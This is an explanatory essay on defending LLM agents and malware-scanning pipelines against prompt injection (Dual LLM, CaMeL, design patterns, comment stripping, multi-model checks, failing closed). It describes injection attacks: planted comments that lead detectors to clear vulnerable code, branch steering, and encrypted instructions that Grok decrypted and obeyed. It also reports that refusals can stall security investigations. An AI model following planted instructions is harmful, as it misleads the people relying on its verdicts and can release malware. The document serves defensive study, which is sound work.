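*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but is never given outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

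Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model outputs a command to fetch the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and gives the model only that name. The privileged model then outputs a command to summarize $VAR1. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and displays it on the privileged model's command. An instruction planted in the email can corrupt the summary, but it can't make the assistant delete the user's mail, because the privileged model, which has that power, never receives the email's text.

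Willison allowed the controller to show the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only after checking that the answer is one of a fixed set of categories, because a category name has no room for a new instruction. A malware verdict meets this condition, but the check doesn't test whether the verdict is correct, so a false "benign" would pass.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because a single programming mistake could expose the privileged model to outside text.

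### CaMeL and the origin of each value

Google DeepMind researchers later found a gap in the design. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with an example in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make it return a different one, and the privileged model, which never sees the address, will follow its original plan and send the document there.

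The researchers' own system, CaMeL (short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning"), tracks the data as well. The privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. Special software runs the program and attaches tags, called capabilities, to every value to record where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from other values inherits their tags. Before each tool call, a security policy checks the tags. Bob's address came from the notes, so the policy can block the email or require the user's approval.

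*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent when every agent used it. The researchers also built an attack that got past CaMeL, in which one agent copied text from a database into its request to a second agent, and the second agent treated the whole request as a trusted user's words. An extended version of CaMeL that sends instructions and outside data separately reduced the success rate to 0.0 percent.

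This protection makes agents less useful. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks. It completed 49. Another 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. CaMeL's policies blocked most of the remaining 26. A real assistant could ask the user for approval in such cases, but Willison quotes CaMeL's creators warning of "user fatigue", in which people who get too many requests approve everything.

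### The 2025 catalogue of patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects six designs that share the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. The last column of the table applies each design to a malware scanner.

| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What a hostile file could still affect |
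|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, but the model can't analyze the file either |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted | The content of those calls, such as the text of a report |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and gives a restricted answer, and a later step combines the answers | The answer about that file |
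| Dual model | The planning model refers to untrusted content only by name | Whatever the reading model returns |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | The values in the program, and which of its branches runs |
| Context minimization | Software deletes text, such as the user's request, once later steps no longer need it | Anything the model wrote before the deletion |

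Map-reduce is the most useful of these for a company that scans many files, because planted text in one file can't change the verdict on another. However, a model reading one file at a time may miss an attack spread over several.

### Authorized actions, wrong verdict

A CaMeL-style plan for the photograph script's mail filter might look like this:

```
text = read_file(sample)
verdict = reading_model("Malicious, benign or undecided?", text)
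if verdict == "benign":
    release(sample)
```

Planted text can make this program release malware by getting the reading model to return "benign", because the program is designed to release files with that verdict. The text can't add a step to the program or make it release a different file.

The tags may not help either, because the hostile text can affect whether the release call happens without appearing in the call. The call contains only the file's identifier, which the company's own software assigned, so a policy that checks the call's contents won't flag it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that tags which follow data but ignore branching don't protect every plan, and notes that CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this channel. But in a scanner every verdict depends on the file, so strict mode would mark every release as tainted. The company would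 then have to approve each release by hand or write an exception that reopens the channel.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes one such exception in a related design called FIDES, which can let yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list pass its policy on the grounds that they give an attacker only limited influence. FIDES's creators left this option off in their own tests. A choice between three verdicts carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which is too little to leak a password but enough for an attacker to get a file released.

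Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a similar case, an assistant that ranks job applicants. If a separate model scores each résumé, a planted instruction can't harm other applicants but can still raise the score of the applicant who planted it. They consider this tolerable because an applicant could get the same result with a particularly good-looking résumé. They make a similar argument about a file that poses as an invoice, since its author could have sent a real one. This reasoning doesn't apply to malware, because an attacker couldn't steal passwords with a truly harmless file.

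In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the weakness in agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planning model writes every branch in advance, and a second model checks the screen for details such as whether a cookie banner is visible. An advertisement disguised as a cookie banner could lead the agent to a malicious website, because the plan already had a branch that allowed clicking on banners. The researchers call this "Branch Steering". They tried cross-checking the screen against the page's underlying code and against another model, but also developed attacks aimed at the limits of each check.

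### Removing comments

One way to keep planted text from influencing the verdict is to keep the model from reading it. Cloudflare recommends removing comments and replacing variable names with neutral ones before analysis. Removing comments does not hide any of a script's behavior from the model.

This works only where comments exist. A compiled program normally has none, and the false cover story in *ALIBI*, by Choi and colleagues, was in a data section, where their analysis software extracted it along with the program's other strings. Deleting all strings would also delete the web addresses and error messages that an analyst needs. Logs have the same problem, because a username typed by an attacker can contain planted text but is also a record of what the attacker did.

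Even in source code, removal covers only part of the file. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) tested removal on models that look for security flaws in C and C++ code. Removing comments and preprocessor directives (instructions handled before the code is compiled) completely stopped attacks that used them, but attacks through variable names and code that never runs still worked. Removal also changed the results on code that nobody had attacked. One model found 1,685 flaws instead of 1,552, an increase of 8.6 percent. This doesn't necessarily mean the model improved, because it would show the same increase if it had only become more likely to flag code.

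Other researchers reject removing all comments because comments help models find flaws. Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) compared less drastic defenses in a separate paper also called *ALIBI*. Their study is the one in which a review board of models dismissed a real flaw because of a planted comment. The table shows how often planted comments, revised over several rounds, made each of four detectors call vulnerable code safe.

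| Defense | OpenVul | VulnLLM-R | Vul-RAG | VulTrial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 91.2% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
| Instruction to distrust comments | 93.9% | 93.8% | 42.3% | 99.0% |
| The same, with a verdict on the code alone first | 91.3% | 92.9% | 48.6% | 100.0% |
| Verdict on the code alone from a separate call | 49.6% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 96.2% |

Instructions to distrust comments did little for three of the four detectors. Some of these detectors repeated the instruction and then stated the comment's claim as fact. A separate call, in which the model never saw the comments, helped much more with OpenVul and VulnLLM-R. It did no better than the instructions with Vul-RAG and made almost no difference with VulTrial, because both systems can later revise the verdict from that call. Vul-RAG looks up new evidence after the verdict. VulTrial's models debate each finding, so a later model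 that had read the comment could persuade the others to drop the correct verdict.

The best defense was a language-model filter that deleted any comment whose claims it couldn't confirm from the visible code. Fewer than 3 percent of the attacks got past it. But Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested it on comments written to fool the detectors, not the filter, so an attacker who adapted to the filter might do better. The filter would also delete the honest note about the camera's clock in Portugal, because it couldn't confirm the note from the script.

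### Narrow questions

A pipeline can also ask the model narrower questions. Cloudflare advises replacing a general question, such as whether a script is abusive, with specific ones, such as whether it is a phishing page or a proxy. For the photograph script, the questions might be whether it reads saved passwords, whether it sends data over a network, and where the data goes.

Questions about what a script does, such as "Does it send data to a server?", are harder to manipulate with planted text than "Is this safe?", because a claim about the script's purpose doesn't answer them. A password thief and a backup tool may both send data to a server, and the model should answer yes for both. The model reports what the code does, and a separate step determines whether that is acceptable.

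A fixed answer format keeps the model from passing planted text on to the next stage, but it doesn't make the answer correct, as the log tests with GPT-4o-mini showed.

The pipeline can also require evidence. If the model reports that the script reads saved passwords, it can cite a line number, and ordinary software can check that the line exists and show it to an analyst. A "no" can't be checked this way because there is no line to cite, and "no" is the answer the attacker wants. A cautious pipeline therefore holds a file if the answer is "yes" but never releases one because of a "no" alone.

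### Checks that planted text can't persuade

Software can check some claims without a language model. Choi and colleagues propose that the software preparing the evidence check what it can and label each claim as verified, unverified or contradicted. If a program's text names a well-known company as its maker, the software can look for that company's digital signature, which an attacker can't produce just by typing the name.

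They also tested skepticism without such checks by telling Gemini 2.5 Pro in the prompt that the attacker controls a file's strings and metadata and that claims in them need verification. Benign verdicts on the 35 disguised malicious programs fell from 29 to 15. That is a large improvement for a few sentences of instructions, but a scanner that still clears 15 of these programs is unusable on its own.

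ESET recommends that no single model have sole authority to declare code safe. Results on the same 35 programs support this. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 called none of them benign, although GPT-5.5 Pro gave 71 percent of them a verdict milder than "malicious", and Claude did so for 43 percent. A pipeline that relied on Gemini alone would have released 30 of the programs in the main test. One that released a file only when all three models called it benign would have released none.

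Several models can still share a weakness. If A and B are two checks, the chance that a malicious file gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

A second check catches more of the malicious files a model misses if the two make unrelated mistakes. Suppose the model misses 33 of 100 malicious files, the rate for the most vulnerable model in Cloudflare's test, and the second check misses 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 7 files get past both. If the second check misses half of the files the model missed, about 17 do. Running the file on an isolated machine and recording what it does is a good second check, because the recording software doesn't interpret comments. But malware can look for signs of such a machine and hide its malicious behavior there, as Skynet's author tried to make it do.

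Conventional antivirus software isn't a fully independent check, because the same modification that misleads the model can also weaken the antivirus. Choi and colleagues found that after they added the cover story, Windows Defender missed 10 of the 39 programs it had originally detected. Defender doesn't interpret the story's meaning, but the added section and altered metadata changed the features it uses to recognize malware.

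Extra checks also produce extra false alarms. If each of two unrelated checks wrongly flags 1 percent of 9,900 harmless files, and either can hold a file, the company has to review

9,900 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 197 files

instead of 99. At ten minutes each, that is about 33 hours of work instead of 16.

### Failing closed

None of these checks help if the pipeline treats a missing verdict as approval. The pipeline should fail closed, releasing a file only when every required check has finished and found nothing wrong. This defeats the purpose of GuardBreaker's request about nuclear weapons, because a file isn't released if the model refuses to read it.

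A rule that inspects each action as it happens can't enforce this by itself, since it has nothing to inspect when an agent does nothing. Nikolaou and colleagues address this by checking the whole plan before it runs, using temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and in what order. A suitable rule for the mail filter would be

AG(received ⇒ AF(released ∨ held))

AG means "at every point on every possible path", and AF means "eventually, on every path", so the rule requires the pipeline to eventually release or hold every file it receives. In a simulated security team, their checker caught all seven faulty plans, including one that never isolated a compromised computer and one that opened a ticket and never resolved it. A simplified version of CaMeL caught one. This isn't a fair comparison, because the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL isn't designed to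 express, but it does illustrate the kind of rule CaMeL doesn't cover. Checking plans this way can guarantee that the pipeline makes a decision, but not that the decision is correct.

Failing closed also gives attackers a way to waste a team's time, since every file that provokes a refusal adds to the queue. Bianco (2026), in *Sorry, I can’t help with that*, warns that refusals can slow or halt an investigation, and that waiting for a person may give an attacker time to finish. He wants security teams to control their own models' restrictions instead of leaving them to an outside provider. A team could then send a refused file to a model it has configured to read hostile material, and involve a person only if that fails.

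### Is planted text always detectable?

Planted text can help a defender, because a comment that tells AI scanners to report the file as clean is itself suspicious. A pipeline that deletes comments loses this clue. Fetterman recommends treating text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. He also makes the stronger claim that planted text "must always be plaintext and therefore is always detectable".

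Encryption can hide planted instructions from a filter that scans only the original text. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes an attack in which Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, put encrypted instructions and their key on a web page. When asked to summarize the page, Elon Musk's Grok assistant decrypted the instructions and followed them. This matters for malware analysis, where decoding hidden text is part of the job. A pipeline can look for planted instructions in the output of every decoding step, but the model may decode them in its own reasoning, which a scan of the file does not cover.

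The second half fails more often, because readable text isn't always recognizable as an attack. FRUITSHELL's comment is easier to flag because it addresses AI by name. A detector can also find the false comment saying that the photograph script uploads to the company's backup service, but nothing in it marks it as an attack, and it looks like thousands of honest comments. Fetterman's claim is reasonable for the explicit orders that make up most of the known cases, but much weaker for context poisoning.

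Harmless files can also contain text that looks planted. Many software projects now include instructions for coding assistants, and programs that use a language model often contain the prompts they send to it. Cloudflare warns that scanners may therefore misclassify legitimate AI applications.

Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 files are malicious and that 10 of these contain text written for AI. If 2 percent of the harmless files also contain such text, a detector that flags all of it raises 208 alarms, 198 of them on harmless files, so fewer than 5 percent of the alarms are real. Now suppose a second detector flags only text that tells a security scanner what to conclude. If all of those 10 malicious files contain such text and just one harmless file does, perhaps a researcher's test sample, about 91 percent of the alarms are real. An alarm from the first detector justifies a closer look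 at most, while one from the second justifies holding the file.

### One script through a complete design

No study here tested all these measures together, but they fit into one pipeline. Suppose the photograph script has 52 lines and sends saved passwords to a remote server. Its author has planted two comments, a fake notice halfway through that the sample has ended and a claim that the server belongs to the company's backup service.

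| Stage | What happens to the script | What the stage stops | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake, by ordinary software | It counts 52 lines and separates comments from code | The fake ending, because the software knows the real length | The claim about the server |
| Search for planted text | It finds the imitation of a pipeline notice and bars automatic release | Open orders and crude forgeries | The claim about the server, which looks ordinary |
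| First model, without tools or comments | It reports that the code reads passwords and sends them out, and cites the lines | Anything planted in comments | Misleading names and strings in the code |
| Second model, which lists the comments' claims | Ordinary software looks for the server in the company's own records and doesn't find it | False claims that a trusted record can contradict | Claims that no trusted record covers |
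| Isolated test machine | It records the script opening the password file and contacting the server | False accounts of what the script does | Malware that detects the test or waits |
| Decision, by fixed rules | The rules hold the file | A refusal, a missing answer or one fooled model | A file that gets past every check |
| Analyst | A person sees the findings, with the author's claims labeled as claims | Mistakes that the rules didn't foresee | Mistakes from haste, or from believing the comment |

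Four stages find a reason to hold this script, so defeating one of them would not get it through. A more careful attacker could drop the fake notice, give the variables innocent names and delay the theft until the script had left the test machine. The search for planted text and the test machine would then find nothing. The script would still have to contain code that reads the passwords and sends them, and the result would depend on whether the first model recognized that code.

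The same strictness works against honest programmers. If a colleague wrote a real backup script for a new server that wasn't yet in the company's records, the pipeline would label the script's true comment "unverified" and might hold the file. A single model that read everything together would probably have understood the script. The pipeline deliberately gives up some of that understanding, because if it accepted explanations it couldn't verify, it would also accept convincing false ones.

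It is also slower, because two model calls replace one and the test machine may need several minutes. Bianco reports that some models in a Talos comparison of 66 set-ups took half an hour to analyze a single log, and that more reasoning sometimes made the results worse. A pipeline can save time by running the quick checks first and stopping as soon as one finds clear evidence of malice. It can't stop when an early check finds nothing, because planted text is meant to produce that result.

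How much the delay matters depends on the material. An attachment on hold can't hurt anyone, and the recipient only has to wait. But while an alert about a break-in waits for review, the intruder remains active. For alerts, failing closed may therefore have to mean cutting the affected computer off from the network before anyone has confirmed the break-in. An attacker who learns this could plant text in a log to make the company disconnect its own machines.
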